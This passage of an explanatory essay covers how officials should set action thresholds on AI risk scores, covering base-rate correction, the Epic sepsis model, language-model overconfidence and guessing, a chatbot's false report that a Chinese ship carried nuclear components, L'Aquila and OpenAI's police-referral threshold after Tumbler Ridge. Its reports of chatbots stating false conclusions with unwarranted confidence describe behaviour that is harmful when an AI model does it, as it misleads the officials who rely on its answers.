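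An agency can collect such records by running the system silently before relying on it. The AI scores every case and the agency stores the scores, but nobody acts on them until there are enough outcomes to compare. Once people respond to warnings, their response can change what happens next or what gets recorded as an event, and a silent run also avoids this problem.

### Correcting for a different base rate

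Sometimes an agency has no local outcomes but does know that the event is rarer locally than in the data the model learned from. This is common, because developers often add extra examples of rare events to the training data so that the model has enough to learn from. Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

**corrected odds = model's odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)**

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. Suppose 20% of the cases in the training data were floods, but the town's base rate is 1%, and the model gives a storm a 50% chance of flooding the town. The model's odds are 1 to 1. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the training data and 1 to 99, or about 0.0101, in the town. The corrected odds are 1 × 0.0101/0.25, or about 0.040, which is a probability of about 4%.

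Dividing by the old prior odds removes the training data's base rate and leaves the likelihood ratio, which is 4 here. The table gives the correction for other outputs of the same model.

| Model's probability | Likelihood ratio | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 36 | 27% |
| 99% | 396 | 80% |

The town should still evacuate at a corrected probability of 4%, since its threshold p\* is just under 2%. A factory with a p\* of 9% should stay open, although it would have closed if it had used the uncorrected 50%.

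The correction assumes that the model was calibrated on its original data and that only the base rate has changed. Floods and harmless storms must each produce the same range of scores as before. An agency with some local outcomes can check this by dividing the observed odds by the stated odds in each row of a table like the first one above. If the base rate is the only problem, the ratio will be about the same in every row. In that table it rises from about 0.2 in the lowest row to about 0.6 in the highest, so a single multiplier would not fix the system and the agency should recalibrate. The agency should also ask the vendor whether the software already makes the correction, because making it twice would be as bad as leaving it out.

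### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have more experience with these problems than most public agencies. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, many without testing it on their own patients.

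Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model detected 33% of the cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About 88% of the alerts were false. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the bell-curve model, 0.63 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 2 for the town's flood system.

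Epic had reported much better results, partly because it and the researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the research team who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which give little information about when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so some alerts probably came too late to be useful.

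Other hospitals got very different results from the same software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, or from slightly worse than chance to good. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In such hospitals, patients without sepsis can look much like those who have it, so the two groups' scores overlap more. A base-rate correction cannot fix that overlap.

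Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits. The new version's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. At its best site, the new version is about as sensitive as the town's imaginary detector.

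The scores still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have needed one of 37. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan and 25% at Emory had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore have had a very different hit rate than it expected, even though both had tuned the model on their own patients.

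The 60% hit rate is also a favorable estimate. The model needs a blood count to work well in a patient's first hour, so Wong and colleagues (2026) excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers Michigan's hit rate to about 42%.

The same study shows why a probability needs a time window. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 20% of the patients whose score crossed the threshold later developed sepsis during their stay. But the model recalculates each score every 15 minutes, and only 5% of the scores above the threshold came within 12 hours before sepsis began. The 20% figure is relevant to deciding whether to put a patient on a watch list, and the 5% figure to deciding whether to call a doctor to the bedside now. Across the four sites, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts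 for each case that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have reduced the number of alerts considerably without making them more accurate.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) tested the second version of a sepsis model silently on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group. The model had been trained on about 250,000 earlier visits to the same group. Its scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An official who read the scores as percentages and wanted to act at an 11% risk would have set the threshold at 11, which is close to the right place by luck. However, the 11% is an average for all patients who scored 9 or higher, so the risk for a patient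 who scores exactly 9 must be lower.

Dutta and colleagues also measured the calibration error, which was between 0.05 and 0.07 depending on the definition of sepsis. Even the lowest average error, 5 percentage points, was larger than the base rate, because only 2.9% of patients met that definition of sepsis. The base rate also varied with the definition, from 2.9% under the one used in most research to 1.2% under the one based on US hospital quality rules. An official has to know exactly which event a probability refers to before asking whether it is right.

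These later evaluations show that the model became more accurate, but they did not measure whether it saved lives. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first.

### Language models

A sepsis model at least produces a number for every patient, whereas a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text, which may indicate confidence with words such as "likely" or not at all. A user can ask for a percentage, but that figure is also generated text and may not match how often such predictions prove correct.

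Forecasting questions are a good test because their answers could not have been in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All five were overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for the best calibrated model and about 40 points for another that was about equally accurate. Only one of the five did better than a forecaster who gave the base rate every time. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, but an agency cannot assume that a more capable model is better calibrated.

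With factual questions, the main danger is that the model guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers encourage guessing by how they grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. The formula for p\* uses the same break-even reasoning.

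Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, which the firm published in November 2026, put this share at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

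The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", and it is as easy to misread as the false alarm rate. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which does not mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. One gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The other gives wrong answers to 4% of them, or one or two, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. The second model is much safer for an official to use, because it usually says "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, and the official then knows to look elsewhere.

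An agency can calibrate a language model's stated confidence like any other score. It can ask the model the same type of question in the same words each time, record the percentages and the outcomes, and plot them in a reliability diagram. If events follow only 30% of the time when the model gives 70%, officials should read 70% as 30%. The result applies only to that model and that type of question, so the agency needs to check again after the model is updated or the wording changes.

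### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, commanders across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that it had come from a chatbot.

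CNN's account relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The information had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

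Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

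CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Accounts also differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command, but in the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials discovered it by examining the analyst's report.

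If the account is right, the uncertainty disappeared in stages. People can read a manifest and some intercepts in more than one way, but the chatbot's answer replaced that evidence with a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst could have seen any doubt in the answer, but the second use of AI put the conclusion into a format that commanders associate with trained analysts and several rounds of checking. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. The commanders who read it were deciding how to board a ship carrying nuclear components, when they should have been asking how likely the ship was to be carrying any.

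A rough calculation shows how much that question mattered. Suppose one suspicious cargo in 1,000 contained nuclear components, and a chatbot correctly classified 95% of the cargoes that contained them and 95% of those that didn't. When it reported nuclear components, it would be right only about 2% of the time. These figures are invented, but such cargoes are surely rare. A mistaken boarding could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers, so p\* for boarding should have been far higher than 2%.

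The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the US armed forces have no common rules for catching AI mistakes when they choose targets.

### When there is no probability

An official who receives a conclusion without a probability can ask for the evidence behind it. For each fact that the action depends on, the report should identify the original document and whether a person observed the fact, an analyst inferred it or an AI generated it. For the ship, this would have meant attaching the manifest lines and intercepts that pointed to nuclear components. Someone who had not seen the chatbot's answer could then have read them and formed a separate view, probably in much less time than it took to prepare a boarding party.

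The official can also ask for confirmation by a second method. If the chance of nuclear components is 2%, and a new piece of evidence is 20 times as likely if they are present as if they are absent, the chance rises to about 29%. This holds only if the two methods make their mistakes independently. A second chatbot that reads the same manifest may well repeat the first one's error, and asking the same chatbot again adds even less evidence. People can easily count one source several times by accident. Newspapers, shipping publications and technology sites around the world ran the story of the ship, but all of them were repeating CNN, so reading five versions gave no more evidence than reading one.

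A track record on similar questions is the nearest substitute for a calibrated probability. If investigators have checked 50 of a system's past reports of banned cargo and found 20 of them correct, 40% is a sensible starting point for the next one. The past cases have to be similar because a chatbot that summarises thousands of ordinary manifests accurately may still be wrong most of the times it reports something extraordinary. A short record can also make a system look more reliable than it is. A system that is wrong one time in ten still has about a 4% chance of being right 30 times in a row.

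All this may yield only a rough range, but the official can compare the range with p\*. The town's p\* is 2%, so if its advisers agree that the chance of a flood is between 5% and 30%, the town should evacuate, and they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If they can only narrow the chance to between 0.5% and 10%, the range includes p\*, and better information could change the decision.

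## Putting values on false alarms and misses

The town's action probability of just under 2% depends on its council's judgement that a missed flood is 50 times as bad as a needless evacuation, a figure no forecast can supply. To arrive at it, a council can add up the losses from each error, ask the people who would bear them, or work backwards from a threshold already in use.

### Adding up the costs

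Suppose a town has 5,000 residents and evacuating them costs £200 each in transport, lodging and lost work, or £1 million in all. Engineers estimate that evacuating before a flood would save 17 lives. To compare those lives with the cost of evacuating, the council needs a price for preventing a death. Governments usually derive one from what people pay, or say they would pay, for safety. If 10,000 people would each pay £300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £3 million to prevent one expected death. At that price, preventing 17 deaths is worth £51 million. Staying put saves the £1 million cost of evacuating, so a miss costs £50 million more than evacuating would have, or 50 times the cost of a false alarm.

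The result is sensitive to the value placed on a life. At £12 million a life, which is closer to the figures American agencies use, a miss would be about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The town would then evacuate for about 25% of harmless storms instead of 9%.

The choice of what to count can matter even more. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) reproduces DeBaun and Sox's 1991 cost estimates for lead-poisoning tests. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct rejection ($168 versus $63), and a miss cost $1,798 more than a hit ($6,159 versus $4,361). A miss was therefore about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, and p\* was 5.5%.

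Nearly all the cost of a miss was indirect, meaning the loss of a person's future productivity. On direct medical costs alone, a miss cost $63 and a hit $1,463, because doctors treat the patients they diagnose. By that measure each missed case saved $1,400, and the cheapest policy was to diagnose nobody. DeBaun and Sox put the indirect cost of a false alarm at zero, which left out a family's weeks of worry. Valuing people by their productivity also gives almost no weight to the retired.

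### Asking the people affected

A council can instead ask residents how many needless evacuations they would accept to avoid one flood without warning. An answer of 50 means they consider a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The answer can include harms with no market price, such as fear or a night on the floor of a school gym.

The question put to residents has to be about extra evacuations, not the system's overall record. At the town's best threshold, there are about 12 false alarms for every flood the system catches. But a small change in the threshold affects only the weakest warnings, and among those there are 50 false alarms for every flood. So with this detector, a resident who thinks that a dozen false alarms per flood is about right is accepting 50 per flood among the weakest warnings. It may be clearer to ask residents whether they would want an order to leave if the chance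 of a flood were 1 in 20, 1 in 50 or 1 in 200. The probability at which a resident's answer changes is that resident's action probability.

The council has to combine residents' answers even though they will disagree. A shopkeeper might accept ten needless evacuations, while the daughter of a bedridden man might accept 500. A few extreme answers can dominate an average, but a median can fail to reflect the answers of the people least able to escape.

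The values also depend on whom the council asks. Kaivanto and Steel report that Lusted (1971) arrived at a ratio of 400 to 1 for diagnosing tuberculosis by asking a physician how valuable correct diagnoses would be and how bad errors would be. The physician's values included the benefit to the patient and to society, but also the physician's own self-esteem, reputation and professional fee, which a patient would have had no reason to count.

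### Reading the ratio off an existing threshold

If an agency already acts at a probability t, the formula for p\* can be solved for the cost ratio that would make t the right threshold:

**miss cost / false alarm cost = (1 − t) / t**

Setting the threshold at a 2% probability implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A 10% threshold implies that it is 9 times as bad, and a 50% threshold implies the two are equally bad. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, so a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%.

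For a threshold on a score, the calculation also requires the base rate and the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. The implied ratio is the odds against the event divided by the slope. Kaivanto and Steel apply this to the 5% significance level conventional in science, which amounts to a 5% false alarm rate. For a test with a d′ of 2, the slope at that rate is 3.63. The table uses the same figures for a flood detector that its vendor has set to a 5% false alarm rate.

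| Base rate | Odds against a flood | Implied miss cost ÷ false alarm cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 275 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 27 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.28 |

Every row uses the same setting, but the implied ratio varies a thousandfold. In the last row, the setting makes sense only if a false alarm is nearly four times as bad as a miss.

This method is good at exposing inconsistencies. An agency that orders an evacuation at a 2% chance of a flood but waits for a 20% chance of a dam failure should be able to explain the difference. But the method does not reveal what anyone believes. Kaivanto and Steel define the implied values as those that would justify the threshold if someone held them, and they note that people may have chosen the threshold out of convenience or habit. Copying an old threshold's ratio into a new system may therefore preserve a ratio that nobody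 deliberately chose.

### Can analysts leave the values to officials?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that setting a threshold for evidence is always a value judgement. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the remaining chance of error is tolerable. How sure the scientist needs to be, Rudner wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be", and that is partly a moral question. He would want much stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

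Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, found that scientists make such judgements at earlier stages too. A scientist who must record a doubtful tissue sample as malignant or benign is already choosing which mistake to risk. People who label training data for an AI system make the same kind of choice when they decide whether a flooded car park counts as a flood.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Gregor Betz argued similarly in 2013 that scientists can avoid judging how much certainty is enough by stating their uncertainty fully in the claim itself. Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. An analyst who reports a 5% chance of a flood has accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough.

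Rudner's answer is correct, but the remaining value judgement is often small. A town can check its forecaster's calibration and then apply its own p\*. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works well when a calibrated probability can reach the official in time, but badly when there are too many cases to report. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't send the police a probability of violence for each of them, so someone at the company has to decide which cases the police see.

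A vendor that ships a default threshold makes a similar decision for its customers, usually without knowing their base rates or costs. An agency that keeps the default adopts the cost ratio it implies, even if nobody has worked it out. The agency should ask the vendor for the hit rate and false alarm rate at several settings, calculate the implied ratio for its own base rate, and consider whether it could defend that ratio in public. Many customers may lack the records or staff to do this, and a poor local choice could be worse than a sensible default. That is a fair reason for a vendor to supply a default, but not to hide the scores or lock the setting.

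### When the costs resist comparison

Some officials will refuse to say how many needless arrests are as bad as one death, and they may be right that no answer is defensible. Several rules let them, or at least appear to let them, choose a threshold without giving a number.

The Neyman-Pearson approach sets a maximum tolerable false alarm rate and catches as many events as possible within it. An official can read the result off the ROC curve. If the town tolerated a rate of 5%, it would evacuate for 64% of floods and order about 50 needless evacuations per 1,000 storms. The total cost would be 230 units, not much more than the minimum of 216.5. The approach works well when the limit has its own justification, such as a legal ceiling or the number of alerts that staff can review. The objection is that any limit implies a cost ratio, which the official can end up using without examining it.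 For the town, a 5% limit implies a ratio of 27 to 1, and on a river where floods are ten times rarer, it implies 275 to 1.

Officials can use minimax regret when they don't know the probabilities. Regret is the difference between how a choice turns out and how the best choice would have turned out, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The town's largest possible regret is 1 if it evacuates, because there may be no flood, and 50 if it stays, because there may be one. Under this rule, the town would therefore evacuate for every storm, with a total regret of 990 units per 1,000 storms, almost twice that of never evacuating. It would do the same even if the chance of a flood were one in a million. Officials also need to know that 50 is worse than 1, so the rule doesn't help if the two harms can't be compared. It is most reasonable for a new kind of threat,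 when any probability would be a guess and the precaution does little harm.

Officials can also set a fixed and very high standard of evidence for acts that nobody can undo, such as shooting down an aircraft. Police can release and compensate a person they have wrongly detained, but not one they have killed. A fixed standard also protects against errors in the probability itself, because even the right p\* doesn't help if the AI's 30% should have been 0.1%. But doing nothing can be irreversible too, as it would be for the 17 people in the town's flood. So to justify a limit on irreversible acts, officials must also argue that killing someone by mistake is worse than failing to save someone by mistake. Many legal and moral traditions accept this, but it has no weight in a calculation that counts only outcomes.

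### Officials' own costs and the L'Aquila earthquake

The official who signs an evacuation order may weigh misses against false alarms differently from the public. A false alarm deprives residents of a night's sleep and a day's pay, and exposes the official to ridicule. A miss may kill residents and end the official's career. Suppose the town's emergency manager fears an inquiry so much that a miss seems 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. With the threshold set to match that ratio, the system would catch 98% of floods but trigger evacuations in 56% of harmless storms. By the council's values, the losses would total 564 units, compared with 500 if the town never evacuated. An official who expects blame for false alarms but not for natural disasters would order too few evacuations.

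Officials in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, faced both pressures in the spring of 2009. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm. On 31 March a group of scientists and officials met in the city to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were releasing energy and that the situation was favourable. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

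In *Are Short-Term Evacuations Warranted?*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) asked whether the authorities should have evacuated L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake. They combined the short-term probability of a large earthquake with estimates of how many people it would kill, and compared the expected loss with the cost of moving everyone out. They concluded that an evacuation would not have been cost-effective, and that future precautions should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on poor soil.

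Both conclusions can hold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it costs €100 to move one person for a day and society will spend €2 million to prevent a death. Moving a person is then worthwhile if their risk of dying that day is above 1 in 20,000. If the chance of a large earthquake that day is 1 in 1,000 and it would kill one resident in 200, the average risk is 1 in 200,000, far below that threshold. But people in a building so weak that one occupant in ten would die face a risk of 1 in 10,000, so moving them is worthwhile.

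The study does not justify what officials told the public. Many people in the area had a habit of going outdoors after a strong tremor, and bereaved relatives said that the reassurances had persuaded their families to stay inside. Sleeping in a car for a night is much less disruptive than evacuating a city, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability. The authorities had good reason not to order an evacuation, but this did not justify discouraging people from taking a small precaution of their own.

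In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution's case was about a careless risk assessment and false reassurance, though news reports often described the offence as failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

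The case shows how badly a miss can harm an adviser personally, even though most of the convictions were overturned. The next adviser has a reason to recommend an evacuation at a probability that doesn't justify one, or to say nothing. A government can reduce this distortion by adopting a threshold in advance and judging officials on whether they followed it, rather than on what happened next.

### Tumbler Ridge

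OpenAI's staff disagreed over the threshold for alerting police months before the public did. About a dozen employees knew of a Canadian account that the company's automated system had flagged in June 2025, according to Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure*. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that they discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but decided against it and closed the account. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, took place on 10 February 2026.

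The reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's test at the time. The company has since loosened that test because, as O'Leary explained, a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, or ban the user. The company notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Each step has its own threshold, which a case must meet to reach the next step.

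OpenAI has not published a probability for any of these steps, so outsiders can't calculate the relative weight it implicitly gives to misses and false alarms. But if "credible" meant more likely than not, that would imply that a missed killing is no worse than a needless referral, which hardly anyone believes. A threshold of 1% would imply that it is 99 times as bad, and many people would still find that ratio too low for a mass shooting.

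However, the harm attributed to a miss should include only what a referral would have prevented. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) "could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but officers might also have visited and found no grounds to act. If a referral has a one-in-five chance of stopping an attack, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to succeed.

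Critics of a lower threshold argue that needless referrals do more harm than the public debate has recognised. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that if the standard is too low, users could face police investigations "or worse", and that the same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. The sociologist Mike Zajko told BetaKit that much of what people type into chatbots could suggest some kind of harm, and that police often lack the expertise to judge it, including when the writer has mental health problems. OpenAI said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. JCCF (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that proposals since the shooting threaten rights to privacy and free expression. People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it might lead to a visit from the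 police.

The base rate supports these critics. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 500 million users were planning an attack, and automated tools caught all of them and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the others. Reviewers would have to find the 50 among about 50,000 harmless people, which is why nobody should send automated flags straight to the police. But the dispute here is whether the human reviewers set the right threshold for the few cases that alarmed them, and the example does not show that they did. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account suggests that the company no longer defends its old threshold.

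Geist thinks that people should judge the company on its process and whether the company followed it, since the outcome is obvious only in hindsight. He objects that a minister had to summon executives to learn what the process was. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and yearly totals of their disclosures to police, and wants the government to set uniform rules if those standards prove too strict. Publishing first makes sense, because a legislature can't choose a better threshold without knowing what the present one produces. So far the company has kept control of the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered Canadian leaders internal changes instead of government oversight, according to Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*.

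The courts may change the company's incentives before any legislature does. By July, families affected by the shooting had sued in California, and the province was preparing its own case (Digital Journal, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, 2026). The province sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). No court has tested that claim. OpenAI has asked to have dozens of the families' claims dismissed, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. It has also refused to give the province the user's chat history, so the public cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

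If the plaintiffs win, missing an attack will become very expensive for AI companies, while the burden of a needless referral will still fall mainly on the user. Companies would then have a reason to refer too many people, much as advisers have had a reason to recommend too many evacuations since L'Aquila.

The published figures cannot show whether that is happening. OpenAI said that its 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that it did not say how many led to arrests or charges. As evidence, the company linked to two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only his side of the conversation. Until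 a court decides, nobody can count the case as a hit or a false alarm.

The company uses a very different threshold for child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its referrals for violence. American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find, and the material is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a referral for violence usually rests on a prediction. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 on the second half of 2026. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many referrals police found justified and how many people committed violence after reviewers decided not to refer them, but the company has not promised to publish either number.

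## Repeated false alarms and alarm fatigue

The formula for p\* does not account for how one warning affects people's response to later ones. The council in the river town counts a needless evacuation as one unit of harm, which covers that night's transport, lodging and lost work but not any effect on the next evacuation. If residents who have left home for nothing a dozen times stay put when a flood does come, the earlier false alarms will have contributed to the disaster, even though the system predicted it correctly.

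Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to warnings after many false or unimportant ones. It commonly happens because people stop believing the warnings or because they receive more than they can handle. A resident may ignore a siren because the last ten were false alarms. A security analyst with 500 alerts and time for 50 may believe that every alert deserves a look and still leave 450 unopened. A manager can often tell the causes apart in a quiet week, when overloaded staff catch up but people who no longer believe the warnings keep ignoring them.

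### When compliance depends on the threshold

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added lost belief to the cost-loss model. Their compliance rate, q, is the share of warnings on which people take the advised action. For a protection cost C, a loss L and an event with probability p, the expected cost is:

- without a warning: pL
- with a warning: qC + (1 − q)pL

The warning therefore saves q × (pL − C), the saving at full compliance multiplied by the compliance rate. For any q above zero, that saving is positive whenever p is above C/L. If people always ignore half of their warnings, the system is worth half as much, but the best threshold stays the same.

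The best threshold changes only if compliance depends on it. A higher threshold lowers the false alarm ratio, and Roulston and Smith assumed that people would then heed more of the remaining warnings. Over many forecasts,

**expected cost = cost without warnings − q × saving at full compliance**

Raising the threshold slightly above C/L removes only warnings for which acting and not acting cost almost the same, so losing them does hardly any harm. If the higher threshold also increases compliance with the remaining warnings, the best threshold is above C/L. The forecaster should keep raising it until the next step would reduce the saving under full compliance by a larger percentage than it would increase compliance.

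Roulston and Smith solved a simple case in which all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common and the compliance rate equals the threshold. If c stands for C/L, the best threshold is

**(2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3**

When protection costs very little compared with the loss (L), this threshold is about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule gives a threshold close to zero. When protection costs 10% of L, this threshold is 59%. Raising the threshold from 10% to 59% would then cut the average cost from 46% of L to 33%. With full compliance and a threshold of 10%, the average cost would be only 9.5% of L.

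The UK's Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggested that imperfect compliance might justify it. But their simple case is an extreme one in which half of all forecasts precede a real event and people ignore 90% of warnings when only 45% are false.

One modelling study varied how often confident forecasts were possible and how strongly people reacted to false alarms. Adjusting the threshold helped most when confident forecasts were common and people were moderately intolerant of false alarms. When acting cost 1% of the loss it would prevent, in the best case a threshold of about 30% cut costs by more than half. When acting cost 50% of the loss, there was little to gain. The gain was also under 5% when events were rare and people were very intolerant, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are seldom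 possible for rare events. A 60% threshold probably implies these conditions.

The gain can be small, as the river town example shows. In the table, compliance equals the threshold raised to the power of 0.2, a form Roulston and Smith used for people moderately intolerant of false alarms. Costs are per 1,000 storms, in multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Cost at full compliance | Compliance rate | Actual cost |
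|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 92% | 216.5 | 46% | 371 |
| **4%** | **61%** | **88%** | **236** | **53%** | **361** |
| 10% | 42% | 77% | 303 | 63% | 376 |
| 20% | 27% | 63% | 368 | 72% | 404 |

The best threshold is now about 4%, twice the original, but moving to it saves only 10 units. Poor compliance costs the town about 155 units at the original threshold. Persuading residents to heed 50% of warnings instead of 46% would save as much as changing the threshold. If residents were much less tolerant of false alarms, so that their compliance rate equaled the threshold, the best threshold would be about 30%, but moving to it would reduce the cost only from 494 units to 472.

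The model's weak point is the compliance curve, which Roulston and Smith called poorly understood. People may base their response on the last few warnings they remember, or do what their neighbours do. The model also assumes that misses don't affect compliance, but a higher threshold means more people face a flood without a warning, and they may trust the next warning less.

### When staff cannot check every alert

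The calculation is different when a team can't check every alert. Suppose a computer security team gets 500 alerts a day and can check 50. Missing a real attack is 100 times as bad as wasting a check, so the threshold p\* is 1/101, or about 1%. The team's software ranks the alerts by their probability of being real.

| Alerts in order of probability | Average probability | Real attacks expected |
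|---|---|---|
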